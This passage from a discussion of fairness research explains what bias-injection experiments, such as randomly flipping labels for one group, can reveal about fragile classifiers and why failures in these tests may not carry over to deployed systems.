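Researchers who run injection experiments make modest claims about them. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot hope to recreate real data bias, but that knowing which classifiers are unstable can still help people design fair systems. They suggest using their procedure to look for weaknesses before a model is deployed. Akpinar and colleagues recommend using their tool only on synthetic data unless the user understands the biases in a real dataset well, and for now they see it as an aid to research and teaching.

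These studies are most useful for finding fragile methods. Randomly flipping labels in one group is about the simplest form of label bias, so if a method fails under a plausible amount of it, a developer has good reason to distrust that method on messier data. Passing doesn't establish that a method is sound, because the test covers only the simple case.

A method that fails in these tests may not fail in a deployed system. The failure may occur only at a level of bias that nobody expects in practice, or come from a software fault, as the prejudice remover's error rate on COMPAS probably did. Real bias could also be easier to handle than injected bias. For example, if labellers mark down only borderline candidates, a model can still learn from correct labels for the strongest ones, whereas random flips would corrupt some of those labels too.
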